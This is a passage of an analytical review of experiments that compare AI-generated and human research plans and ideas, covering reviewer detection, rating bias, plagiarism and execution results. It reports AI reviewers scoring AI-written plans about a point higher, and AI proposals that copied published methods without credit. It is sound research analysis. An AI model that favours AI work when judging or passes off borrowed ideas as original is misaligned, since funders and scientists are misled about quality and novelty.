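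Liu and colleagues report that the AI plans' lead shrank as the human plan's score rose, with a correlation of −0.95. They conclude that the comparison depends on how much effort each expert put in. That is plausible, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lead is the AI score minus the human score. If the AI plans had scored about the same on every project, their lead would have shrunk as human scores rose, whatever the reason for the higher human scores.

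The reviewers guessed each plan's authorship before rating it, so their guesses may also have influenced the ratings. A penalty like the one in the *Stroke* essay contest could have lowered the AI plans' scores, but Liu and colleagues do not break the ratings down by guessed author.

### The cues and how the reviewers used them

The reviewers suspected an AI when a plan looked "too clean", followed a tight five-step structure or cited nothing. They were also suspicious of round or unrealistic timings, irrelevant tools and machine-learning buzzwords. They thought a human had written a plan when it cited papers by author and year, used "we", had a modest scope or included odd jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs". They took references to a particular instrument or survey, such as the planned satellite LiteBIRD, as a sign that the author came from a particular institute.

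Reviewers often interpreted these cues in opposite ways, with one taking a feature of a plan as a sign of a human and another taking the same feature of the same plan as a sign of an AI. One reviewer guessed "AI" because they had "already selected two humans". Each project had only one human plan, so if both selections were for the same project, at least one was wrong.

Some of the reviewers' cues were also poor. The template allowed five steps, and the human plan on inflation had five, as did the three AI plans. ChatGPT's plan for that project was the one that mentioned LiteBIRD. Reviewers treated a tacked-on language-model step as a sign of AI, but in the goal paragraph, the expert on the laser project had suggested using language models, so any author who followed the instructions might have included such a step.

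Many of these cues, such as saying "we", have little to do with quality, and a very clean structure probably raises a plan's rating. This may be why the reviewers could recognise so many AI plans without rating them lower.

### Two AI reviewers with no errors

In mid-2026, Liu and colleagues gave the same task to two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, both at their highest reasoning setting. Each classified all 32 plans correctly.

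The test was easier because the models received all the plans together and the four plans for each project had the same title, so the models, like the human reviewers, could compare the four and look for the odd one out. Luck is still not a realistic explanation for finding all eight human plans. Even a judge who knew that each project had exactly one human plan would guess all eight correctly only once in 65,536 attempts. However, eight human plans are too few to show that a model rarely mistakes human work for AI writing. A judge that makes this mistake on 30% of human plans would still have about a 6% chance of making no mistakes on these eight.

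A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised every human plan but only 67% of the AI plans. Liu and colleagues describe this as worse than the human reviewers, but that is true only of the share of AI plans recognised. The model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on human and AI plans) was 83%, compared with about 76% for the humans, because it never mistook a human plan for an AI one.

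The perfect scores show that the text contained signs of who wrote it. The least accurate human reviewer read the same 32 pages as Claude Opus 4.8 and was wrong about 13 of them. Whether AI and human texts are "indistinguishable" therefore depends on the judge, and a better judge can sometimes tell apart texts that others could not. Desai and colleagues tested models on 860 documents of many kinds and found that accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026.

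The two AI reviewers named much the same cues as the physicists but applied them consistently. They also cited generic promises, such as a "public white paper", as signs of AI, and specific numerical ranges and cautious checks on simulated data as signs of a person. The models gave these reasons when asked, but the reasons may not be what produced the classifications.

#### A point more for AI plans

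The AI reviewers agreed with the physicists about the human plans but scored the AI plans about a point higher than the human ones.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Physicists: human plans | Physicists: AI plans | Claude Opus 4.8: human plans | Claude Opus 4.8: AI plans | ChatGPT Pro 5.5: human plans | ChatGPT Pro 5.5: AI plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 3.69 | 3.77 | 3.75 | 4.88 | 3.75 | 4.96 |
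| Methods | 3.72 | 3.46 | 4.13 | 4.71 | 3.75 | 4.50 |
| Resources and tools | 3.38 | 3.55 | 3.13 | 4.34 | 3.25 | 4.38 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risk | 3.31 | 3.24 | 3.38 | 3.96 | 3.13 | 3.80 |
| Overall | 3.52 | 3.51 | 3.59 | 4.47 | 3.47 | 4.41 |

The gap was widest for clarity and resources, where a neat layout and a long list of tools count most. It was roughly half as large for methods, the aspect on which the physicists slightly favoured the human plans. The physicists gave ChatGPT's plans the lowest overall scores and both AI reviewers gave them the highest, so the AI reviewers were not simply favouring plans written by their own makers' models.

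Liu and colleagues call this a pro-AI bias. The gap remained when they had a model rate all the plans before judging authorship (4.51 for AI plans, 3.50 for human ones), so the authorship question did not cause it. But calling the gap a bias presumes that the physicists' scores were more accurate, and the experiment had no independent measure of a plan's quality. The scoring guide gave top marks for listing tools precisely and addressing risks clearly. The AI reviewers may have applied it literally, while the physicists may have discounted a risk paragraph that looked like boilerplate.

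Other work makes bias the more likely explanation. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that changing a paper's language without changing its research content can change the outcome of an AI review. *LLM-REVal* (2025) examined 15 pairs of human and AI-written papers in which AI reviewers had most strongly favoured the AI paper. People who checked these pairs chose the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI paper in 33.3%. Because the pairs were extreme cases, the figures do not describe papers in general, but they show that AI reviewers can strongly favour papers that people like less.

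If funders used such reviewers, applicants could gain by having a model write their plans, even if the research were no better. The US National Institutes of Health already prohibits its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques.

### People who can tell

People can also become much better judges. Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas (2026), in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*, tested one student from outside their project on 60 published introductions to applied linguistics articles and 60 that Claude Opus 4.8 had written for the same articles. Claude was given the rest of each article, details of the cited works and a target length.

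The student correctly identified the source of 108 of the 120 plans, mistaking six AI-written plans for human work and six human plans for AI work. The hit rate was 90% and the false-alarm rate 10%, giving a d′ of about 2.6, compared with close to zero for the urologists who judged Claude's abstracts.

Part of the difference must come from the student's preparation. Before starting, the student had studied the linguist John Swales's standard account of introductions, in which authors describe a field, point out a gap in it and then present their own study as filling the gap. The student had also read a summary of how human and AI introductions in the collection differed. Human authors often change the order of these stages, and 28% of the published introductions left out a whole stage. The models nearly always included all three, and none of their 608 introductions in the full collection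 began with the authors' own study.

For half of Claude's introductions, the prompt explained Swales's account and said that the stages could appear in any order. The student identified all 30 of these as AI-written, compared with 24 of the 30 written without the explanation. Claude apparently treated a description of what authors can do as a list of things to include. The physics plans, with their long lists of tools and standard paragraphs on risk, may have had a similar problem.

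The student cited the structure of the argument as a reason for 118 of the 120 judgments and writing style for only 15. But the experiment had only one reader, and the summary described the same collection the test texts came from. Without an unprepared reader for comparison, the experiment cannot show how much the preparation helped.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, compared different kinds of readers on the same texts. They hired nine freelancers to judge 60 non-fiction articles, half from American publications and half written by GPT-4o.

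| Readers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four who did not use language models for writing | 57% | 52% | 0.1 |
| Five who often did | 93% | 3% | 3.3 |

A researcher who had hired only the first four readers would have concluded that people cannot distinguish GPT-4o's articles from human ones. The two groups were almost equally confident, at 4.03 and 4.39 out of 5. The less experienced readers treated any unusual word as a sign of AI and thought correct grammar suggested a human writer. The experienced readers recognised the words and sentence patterns that models overuse, and knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do.

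Russell and colleagues gave the readers no training or feedback. They found one excellent reader in their first group and recruited four more with a similar background, so the first result partly reflects selection. But the five then judged another 240 articles, including some by newer models and some that the researchers had disguised. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

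Individual readers could still fail badly. One caught 93% of GPT-4o's paraphrased articles but only 17% of those by the later model o1-pro, and none after the researchers instructed o1-pro to avoid typical signs of AI. This reader had mistaken o1-pro's contractions and slang for signs of a human writer. A majority vote works well partly because different readers look for different things.

The articles were journalism, and Russell and colleagues make no claim about scientific papers. Still, their result casts doubt on sweeping statements about what people can detect. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) concludes from 2,318 judgments of news texts that people cannot tell machine text from human writing, whichever model wrote it. That may well be true of its participants, but not necessarily of people who work with such text every day. Differences in the physicists' experience with language models might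 explain some of the spread between 59% and 88%, although Liu and colleagues do not report that experience.

### What the experts had already done

The AI plans were only partly the models' own work. The experts chose all eight questions, and some of their goal paragraphs also specified much of the method. The paragraph for the laser project named the statistical technique, and the one on distant galaxies named the simulated catalogue and the quantities to study. The models then arranged the work into steps and filled in details. Liu and colleagues deliberately left the novelty of the ideas out of the ratings because the ideas were the same for every author.

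The human plans also set a modest standard. Students and postdocs wrote them, supervisors helped develop the students' projects, and at least one plan was for an internship. A tie on a single page does not show that AI can match an experienced scientist writing a full grant application. Another weakness is that the reviewers were also authors. They knew the experiment's purpose and may have recognised colleagues' projects or writing styles, which would have made the human plans easier to identify.

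The reviewers also had little to check, because the one-page plans had no reference lists. Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, asked mid-2025 models to find literature for the same eight projects. About 3% of the references did not exist, and another 64% were real papers with at least one wrong detail, such as the author, year or link. Fewer than 6% of the references overlapped with the experts' choices, although a paper counted as a match only if the model and the experts had put it in the same category. Reviewers would probably have identified the 2025 models more often if the plans had been longer and included references. This might not help them identify a newer model, since ChatGPT Pro 5.5 made no such errors in a test on one project.

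Nobody carried out any of the 32 plans, so the physicists' feasibility ratings were predictions. Experiments on research ideas have shown that scores can fall once researchers try to do the work.

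## Research ideas judged before anyone tries them

In the physics experiment, experts chose every question and the models only planned how to answer it. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, instead gave a model a broad topic, such as reducing false statements by language models, and had it find a specific problem and propose a new method for solving it. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), which studies how computers handle human language, did the same task. Blinded reviewers from the field rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones.

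The experiment involved 104 researchers, most of them PhD students. Forty-nine wrote ideas and 79 reviewed them. These groups included 24 people who did both, but none reviewed their own idea. All the ideas concerned prompting, or finding better ways to instruct an existing language model. Si and colleagues chose this area partly because researchers could later carry out the ideas without much computing power. Each writer picked one of seven topics, and the team matched every human idea with an AI idea on the same topic. Writers had ten days and reported spending 5.5 hours on average. They earned $300 each, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best-rated ideas.

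### From 4,000 seed ideas to a handful

The AI ideas came from a pipeline built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each topic it worked as follows:

1. Claude searched Semantic Scholar, an online index of research papers, collected up to 120 papers and scored them for relevance and interest.
2. Claude wrote about 4,000 short "seed" ideas. Its prompt contained six examples based on published papers and the titles of its earlier ideas, which it was to avoid repeating. Half the time, the prompt also included ten of the retrieved papers' titles and abstracts.
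3. A program measured how similar the ideas were in meaning and removed near-duplicates, which left only about 200.
4. Claude expanded the remaining seeds into full proposals. It then compared each one with the ten most similar papers it could find and discarded any that matched an existing paper or looked impractical. This removed about 1%.
5. The proposals entered a tournament in which Claude compared two at a time and gave a point to the better one. Each round paired proposals with similar scores, and after five rounds the top scorers went to the reviewers.

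Si and colleagues tested Claude as a referee on 1,200 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, which they rewrote as proposals. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, Claude picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time.

### Three sets of ideas in one style

Reviewers rated 49 ideas in each of three conditions. Human writers produced the first set, and the second contained the AI ideas that ranked highest in Claude's tournament. For the third, the first author, Chenglei Si, read the AI proposals and chose the best himself. Only about a third of his choices were also in the tournament's set. The team disclosed that Si had expected the AI to do better than the humans, while his two co-authors had expected no difference.

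All the proposals followed one template, from a problem statement to a fallback plan in case the method failed. A language model then edited them into the same writing style, and Si checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test of this editing, expert judges who tried to tell AI ideas from human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Si and colleagues do not report how many judges or ideas the test included, so it is weak evidence that reviewers could not recognise the source. The AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902, and reviewers may have taken the extra length for thoroughness.

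### More novel, but not clearly better

The reviewers wrote 298 reviews and spent about half an hour on each. They scored the ideas from 1 to 10.

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas ranked by Claude | AI ideas chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
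| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead in novelty held up in all three of the team's analyses. Counting every review separately gave p < .01 for the ideas ranked by Claude. Because reviews of the same idea are not independent, the team also averaged the scores for each idea, which gave p = .03. The third analysis compared each reviewer's average score for AI ideas with their average for human ideas, so that lenient or harsh reviewers could not distort the result. The AI ideas led by 0.94 points (p < .01). The number of reviewers makes this result much firmer than those from panels of four or eight.

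The other differences were less certain. The AI ideas' lead in excitement was significant when the team treated each review (p = .04) or each reviewer (p = .01) as one data point, but not when it treated each idea as one (p = .08). Differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness were not significant in any of the three tests, although AI ideas had a small lead in effectiveness (p = .027) in a further statistical model that accounted for topics, ideas and reviewers together.

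Based on each idea's average score, the 90% interval for the AI ideas' feasibility runs from about 0.7 points below the human ideas to 0.2 above. The AI ideas could therefore have been almost as far behind on feasibility as they were ahead on novelty, so the result does not show that they were equally practical.

The AI ideas' lead in novelty was moderate. A randomly chosen AI idea would score higher on novelty than a randomly chosen human idea about two times in three. On the reviewers' scale, a novelty score of 5 meant that an idea did not differ enough from existing work for a new paper, and 6 meant that it probably did. An overall score of 5 meant that an idea was just below the standard of a major conference, and the human ideas and the AI ideas ranked by Claude both averaged slightly less than that.

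Overall scores correlated with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10), so an idea could score well even if reviewers doubted that anyone could carry it out. Reviewers often complained that AI ideas were vague about implementation or used unsuitable datasets. One proposal required retraining a model with 176 billion parameters, although the pipeline's instructions called for feasible projects. Reviewers found the human ideas more practical but often saw them as small changes to known techniques. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports that when 43 researchers later carried out ideas of both kinds, the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

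Reviewers also disagreed a lot about individual ideas. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups, used one group's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of ideas, and checked whether the other group agreed. It agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 66.0% and 71.9% among reviewers at two machine-learning conferences, who had experimental results to judge. Random disagreement mostly cancels out in an average over 49 ideas, so it cannot easily explain the novelty lead, but a mistake shared by most reviewers could.

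### The best of 200 against one each

Each human writer submitted one idea, while the pipeline's ideas were selected from thousands. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the experiment as comparing two processes for generating and selecting ideas, and ask that future studies report how much selection each side's ideas went through.

The machine's advantage was smaller than the figure of 4,000 suggests, because about 95% of the seed ideas were near-duplicates. The tournament selected 4 to 11 winners per topic from about 200 proposals. Claude was also poor at predicting what reviewers would like. When Si and colleagues tested it on telling the reviewers' highest-rated ideas from their lowest-rated ones, it was right only 53.3% of the time. If Claude is that inaccurate, having more ideas to choose from would help it little, though the test may understate its ability because many of the ideas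 in it had already won the tournament.

The ideas that Si chose himself better show how much selection can affect scores. They scored about half a point higher overall than Claude's choices but only 0.17 points higher on novelty. The AI ideas' lead in novelty therefore probably comes more from the kind of idea Claude writes than from selection. The experiment did not include a random sample of unselected AI ideas, which would have tested this directly.

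The human writers generally did not submit their best ideas. In a survey afterwards, 37 of the 49 said they had come up with their idea for the experiment, and the other 12 already had theirs. On average, they ranked it in the top 43% of their own past research ideas, which makes it fairly typical. However, they were comparing it with ideas they had actually worked on, which they had presumably chosen over many others. So Claude's selected ideas were compared with respectable but ordinary ideas, mostly from PhD students. Si and colleagues planned a further comparison with papers accepted at a major conference to find out how AI ideas compare with stronger human work.

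### Experts who were told to look for copying

Reviewers can call an idea unoriginal only if they know or can find the earlier work. Si and colleagues encouraged their reviewers to search online, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to papers that made an idea less novel. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 NLP experts to focus only on finding such papers.

Gupta and Pruthi generated new proposals with the same pipeline, but with 500 seed ideas per topic instead of 4,000. The experts checked 36 of these, four AI proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that automates machine-learning research from the idea to the written paper. They scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the document's method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant that it had taken a large part of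 its method from two or three papers without credit. Whenever an expert gave a 4 or 5, the team emailed the earlier papers' authors and adjusted the score based on their replies.

The original authors confirmed 12 of the 50 cases (24%), of which seven were direct copies and five were combinations. The share rises to 36% if six more cases are included for which the team could not get confirmation. Experts judged only two documents completely original. Of the 40 proposals from Si and colleagues' pipeline, nine were confirmed, which is about the same share.

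One of the direct copies was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a proposal for measuring how sure a language model is of its answers. Its method followed a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues step by step under different names. For instance, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph". In the 2024 experiment, reviewers gave this proposal an average overall score of 6, just above the standard for a major conference, and none identified the source.

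The new instructions clearly helped the experts find sources, but they also made exaggeration more likely. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts they hypothesized that AI proposals contain significant plagiarism, asked them to focus on strong cases, and recommended a mindset that began "I am suspicious of LLMs being able to generate novel research". In four cases, the original authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more.

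Gupta and Pruthi argue that these checks, and the publication of all the documents, protect their result from the experts' bias. Their argument is mostly convincing for the confirmed cases, although researchers may be quick to recognise their own work in someone else's proposal. The team did not check low scores, so it did not correct errors where an expert had missed a source, which could easily happen with limited time.

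A more serious weakness is that nobody checked human proposals for borrowing in the same way. Si and colleagues had removed one of their 50 human ideas because it essentially paraphrased an existing abstract, but they did not search as thoroughly as Gupta and Pruthi's experts. The 24% figure therefore shows that many AI ideas were less original than they seemed, but not that AI systems borrow more than PhD students do.

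This much borrowing could still explain the AI ideas' entire lead in novelty. Suppose the 2024 reviewers had recognised the same share of ideas as borrowed and, in line with their scoring scale, given direct copies a 1 for novelty and combinations a 3. If those ideas had originally received average scores, the AI average would fall from 5.64 to about 4.8, the same level as the human average. The human average might also fall under the same scrutiny.

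Even software has trouble detecting copied ideas when it has to find the source itself. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet could detect the copying. It did so 89% of the time when given the original paper and 51% when it had to search for it. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 disguised proposals they tried. The pipeline's own novelty check also relied on a search, which may be why it removed so few proposals.

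### What makes scientists want to use an AI idea

Scientists who have written a paper know the earlier work on its question, so they should be better placed than most reviewers to judge a new idea about it. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment with such judges. The researchers invited 112,101 scientists with recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. About 6% took part, and 5,259 of them provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings. These scientists resembled non-respondents in age, publications, citations and past use of AI in research, although they may have been more curious about AI ideas.

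For each paper, a language model extracted the central question, the background facts and the authors' hypotheses. One question was why borrowers repay loans more reliably when a whole group is liable for each member's debt, and the authors hypothesized that group members watch and pressure one another. The team discarded any text that came too close to revealing the authors' answer, then gave only the question and background to 26 models. Each author rated five AI hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea.

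The experiment did not include ratings of human ideas, so it cannot show whether the AI ideas were better or worse. It does show what scientists look for when deciding whether to use an AI idea. When a scientist rated one idea a point more likely to be true than another, their willingness to adopt it was 0.31 points higher, other ratings being equal. An extra point for feasibility added 0.13 points, and an extra point for novelty added 0.12. The likelihood of being true counted slightly more in biology and medicine than in social science, perhaps because failed experiments in biology and medicine cost more.

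Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own. Among ideas with the same ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability, a 0.1 increase in similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with a 0.13-point increase in willingness. Bao and colleagues call similarity the strongest single driver, but moving from the lowest to the highest probability rating would raise willingness by about 2.5 points, roughly twice as much as moving from no similarity to complete similarity. The coefficient for similarity (1.28) is larger than the one for probability (0.31) because it covers the entire similarity scale, while the other covers one point on a nine-point scale.

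The authors rated similar ideas as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. Vanity may explain some of this, but they also had better evidence, because they had usually just tested something similar.

The most cited scientists in a field were slightly less willing to adopt an idea than the least cited, by 0.16 points, although they did not rate its quality lower. The gap was about half a point in social science, where scientists also gave the AI ideas the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability.

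The models rarely suggested that an effect might not exist, and all 26 proposed such null hypotheses less often than the human authors did. The comparison is a little unfair because authors may write up a null hypothesis after seeing their results, while the models had no data. Models that answer without first reasoning at length also tended to produce similar ideas for the same question, much as most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 4,000 attempts had been near-duplicates.

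## Research ideas after researchers carried them out

A reviewer who reads a proposal has to guess whether its method would work. In an execution study, researchers carry out the proposed ideas so that judges can score the results instead. Si and colleagues ran such a study in 2025, using ideas from their 2024 experiment. The AI ideas had scored higher than the human ideas as proposals, but they scored slightly lower after researchers carried them out, a difference that could be due to chance.

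### A hundred hours on each idea

Forty-three researchers each carried out one idea, 19 of them a human idea and 24 an idea from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another 23 people began but did not finish, one because the idea was too vague and the rest for personal reasons.

The researchers named their preferred topics. The team then gave each of them a random idea from those topics, without revealing whether a person or an AI had written it. This prevented the researchers from choosing the most appealing ideas and spread skill and experience by chance between those given human ideas and those given AI ideas.

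The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They worked an average of 103 hours, for $20 an hour and a $600 bonus. They could keep the project as their own. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method.

Fifty-eight blinded reviewers then read the papers and the code. They wrote 181 reviews, four or five for each project, and spent an average of 52 minutes on each review, compared with about half an hour in 2024.

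### Expected and actual effectiveness

In 2024, reviewers had to predict how effective each proposed method would be, but in 2025 they could judge from the experimental results. On the 2025 scale, a 3 meant that the method mostly did no better than existing ones, a 5 meant mixed results, and a 6 meant noticeable improvements on some datasets or measures.

The AI ideas' average score fell by 1.88 points, from 6.00 before execution to 4.13 afterwards. The human ideas' average fell by 0.05, from 4.83 to 4.78. Reviewers had expected the typical AI idea to bring noticeable improvements, but the results after execution were between mixed and no improvement. They had expected roughly mixed results from the human ideas, and the scores after execution matched that expectation.

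The other measures followed a similar pattern.

| Measure (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after | How much further AI ideas fell | How far AI ideas finished behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 (p = .025) | 0.17 (p = .586) |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 (p = .001) | 0.59 (p = .175) |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 (p = .004) | 0.56 (p = .175) |

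An overall score of 4 meant a paper was not good enough for a major conference, and 3 meant a clear rejection, so the average project in both groups was below the standard for a major conference. The two groups' scores also overlapped a good deal. Si and colleagues published eight randomly chosen projects in full. The five based on AI ideas scored from 2.3 to 5.0 overall, and the three based on human ideas scored from 3.0 to 5.3.

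### Which differences are significant

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures (p = .003 for effectiveness). Across the 43 projects, the final scores of the two groups did not differ significantly on any measure. For effectiveness, the p-value of .266 implies a 95% interval from about 0.4 points in favor of the AI ideas to about 1.7 points in favor of the human ideas.

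The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers of the proposals overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but it does not show that the AI ideas led to worse research.

The falls probably give a clearer result because the difference between them is a bigger number. For effectiveness, it adds the AI ideas' initial lead (1.17 points) to their final deficit (0.66), which makes 1.83. If both groups had finished level, the AI ideas would still have fallen 1.17 points further. Si and colleagues' explanation is that comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes differences in quality between ideas. That would help if ideas that scored well at first also tended to score well later, but they did not.

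#### Counting reviews or counting ideas

Si and colleagues also analysed the final scores with each of the 181 reviews as a separate data point. Human ideas were rated significantly higher on effectiveness, excitement, soundness (a new measure of technical quality) and overall score (p = .01 for each). Only the difference in novelty was not significant.

The averages are almost the same in both analyses. For effectiveness, they are 4.84 and 4.12 when each review counts once, and 4.78 and 4.13 when each project counts once. The conclusions differ because reviews of the same project are not independent. When a method fails, the analysis by review counts the low scores from its four or five reviewers as separate failures. The 181 reviews contain about as much information on effectiveness as 65 independent ones would, by a rough calculation from the published figures.

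The tests on reviews were also one-sided, checking only whether AI ideas did worse, which halves the p-value. This matters less, because two-sided tests would still have been significant. The study compares ideas, of which there were only 43, so the analysis by project is the one to rely on.

### Other explanations for the fall

#### Changes to the ideas

The researchers made an average of 3.1 changes to each AI idea and 2.9 to each human one. Si and colleagues checked all the changes and found that they concerned experimental details and did not alter the core methods. Some changes must have helped the AI ideas. For example, one proposal included a dataset that did not exist, which the researcher removed.

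The blinded reviewers also compared each finished paper with an outline of the original idea. They rated the projects based on AI ideas 6.42 out of 10 for faithfulness and those based on human ideas 6.48. Code quality was 3.58 out of 5 in both groups. Careless or unfaithful work on the AI ideas is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

Researchers spent an average of 113 hours on the human ideas and 94 on the AI ideas, although those with AI ideas reported knowing their topics slightly better. The extra time may have helped the human ideas a little. Researchers could also have spent longer on the human ideas because those ideas were better, since people have less reason to keep working on a method that is clearly failing.

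#### Human evaluations that nobody ran

Six of the 24 AI ideas called for people, such as native speakers or cultural experts, to evaluate a model's answers. The researchers replaced these evaluations with automatic scoring to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed this change.

Replacing human judges with a language model clearly hurt at least one project, on adapting a model's language to different cultures. A reviewer of the proposal had thought the planned analysis with native speakers could be a major contribution, but a reviewer of the finished project complained that it was hard to tell whether the answers had really improved.

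Even so, these six ideas do not explain the general fall in scores. When Si and colleagues left them out, the AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell slightly more, by 1.92 points instead of 1.88. It's also reasonable to count an impractical evaluation against an idea, since the instructions asked for projects that someone could finish within three months.

#### Stricter standards for finished work

Reviewers of the finished projects commented far more than reviewers of the proposals on experimental design, computing costs and missing comparisons with other methods. The proposal reviewers had often assumed that the experiments would succeed. One wrote of an AI-generated idea for reducing social bias, "This is pretty hard to predict", and said it would make a solid paper if the experiments worked.

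The overall score fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and by 0.63 for the human ideas. Reviewers may have been harsher on finished papers in general, which could explain the human drop, but that alone should have lowered both scores by about the same amount. The human scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness barely changed. Reviewers may still have been harsher about effectiveness, if the human ideas also worked better than expected and the two effects cancelled out.

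Reviewers may also find faults in a finished paper that are hard to see in a proposal, and the AI ideas may have had more of these faults. This would explain why the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas, so it supports the study's conclusion.

#### Regression to the mean

An unusually high score is typically due partly to luck, so a second measurement tends to be closer to the average. This is called regression to the mean. It could have exaggerated the drop in the AI ideas' scores if the ones that researchers carried out happened to get generous first scores.

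Readers can check this because the 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues reports the initial scores for all the human ideas and both sets of AI ideas.

| Effectiveness (1 to 10) | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool, before execution | 5.10 | 5.48 (ranked by Claude), 5.57 (chosen by Si) |
| Ideas carried out, before execution | 4.83 | 6.00 |
| Ideas carried out, after execution | 4.78 | 4.13 |

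The AI ideas that researchers carried out had scored about half a point above the AI averages, and the human ideas they carried out had scored about a quarter of a point below the human average. The first reviewers agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance, so a new panel would probably have scored the same proposals closer to those averages.

Measured from those averages, the AI ideas fell by about 1.4 points and the human ideas by about 0.3, a difference of about 1.1 points instead of 1.8. Regression to the mean could account for about two-fifths of the reported difference in effectiveness. The remaining difference is about two standard errors from zero, which is borderline for statistical significance, so the published p-value of .003 probably overstates the evidence.

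Luck cannot explain the fall in novelty in the same way. The AI ideas that researchers carried out initially scored 5.78 for novelty, about the same as the two AI sets in the pool (5.62 and 5.78), but their score still fell by about a point.

This result is strange because testing a method does not make it less original. The later reviewers spent longer on each project, so they may have found more of the earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi showed how much earlier work the first reviewers could have missed. Disappointing results may also have made the ideas seem less original. Ideas with larger drops in overall score tended to have larger drops in novelty score as well (a correlation of 0.81).

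### First scores as predictions

The scores given before execution were poor predictors of which individual ideas would do well. The table shows their correlations with the scores given after execution, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none.

| Measure | Human ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 0.21 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 0.02 | 0.17 |
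| Overall | 0.16 | −0.09 |

The AI proposals that reviewers found most exciting tended to disappoint once researchers carried them out, but with only 24 ideas, the correlation of −0.32 could easily be due to chance. The sample is also too small to rule out moderate positive correlations. For the effectiveness of the human ideas, for example, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.5.

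Part of the problem is that reviewers disagreed so much about the proposals. An average of two to four inconsistent scores is a poor predictor, even if the reviewers have some insight. This affects human and AI ideas alike, so a panel like this one would be a poor way to choose a single idea to pursue.

The AI ideas as a group could have scored too high only if the reviewers also shared a mistake. For example, they may have given credit for unfamiliar terms, or for ambitious experiments without asking whether anyone could run them.

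The result comes from one 2024 model and only from research on prompting. Ideas that need large new datasets or months of training might turn out differently.

### Newer models and the papers of 2026

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals by newer models with papers that researchers later published. Six models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models, which are learned simulations of an environment. The models wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The published papers came from the same areas and appeared between January and August 2026.

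The six models were released between April 2025 (Llama 4 Scout) and September 2026 (K2 Horizon). They included lightweight models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but none of the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Zhong and colleagues used a language model to check whether a proposal and a paper shared the same type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Even human papers rarely match each other on all of these, so the standard was how often the 2026 papers matched one another. On average, the AI proposals reached 18% of that level for ideas and 26% for the literature they cited.

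The proposals shared problems with human papers much more often than they shared approaches. In machine learning systems, 28% of the 2026 papers shared a problem with another 2026 paper, and 4% shared an approach. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals shared a problem with 1% to 2% of the papers and an approach with at most 0.2%.

A valuable idea might be one that nobody else has had, so an idea can be good without matching a later paper. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, but human reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings.

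#### A blinded review of 192 documents

For this review, Zhong and colleagues took 96 AI proposals and 96 of the human papers from 2026. Half the documents in each group had a match in the other group. Eleven people with reviewing experience rated the documents, with two rating each document. The team converted all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Average rating (0 to 100) | 2026 papers | AI proposals | Difference |
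|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | −4.3 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | −8.7 |
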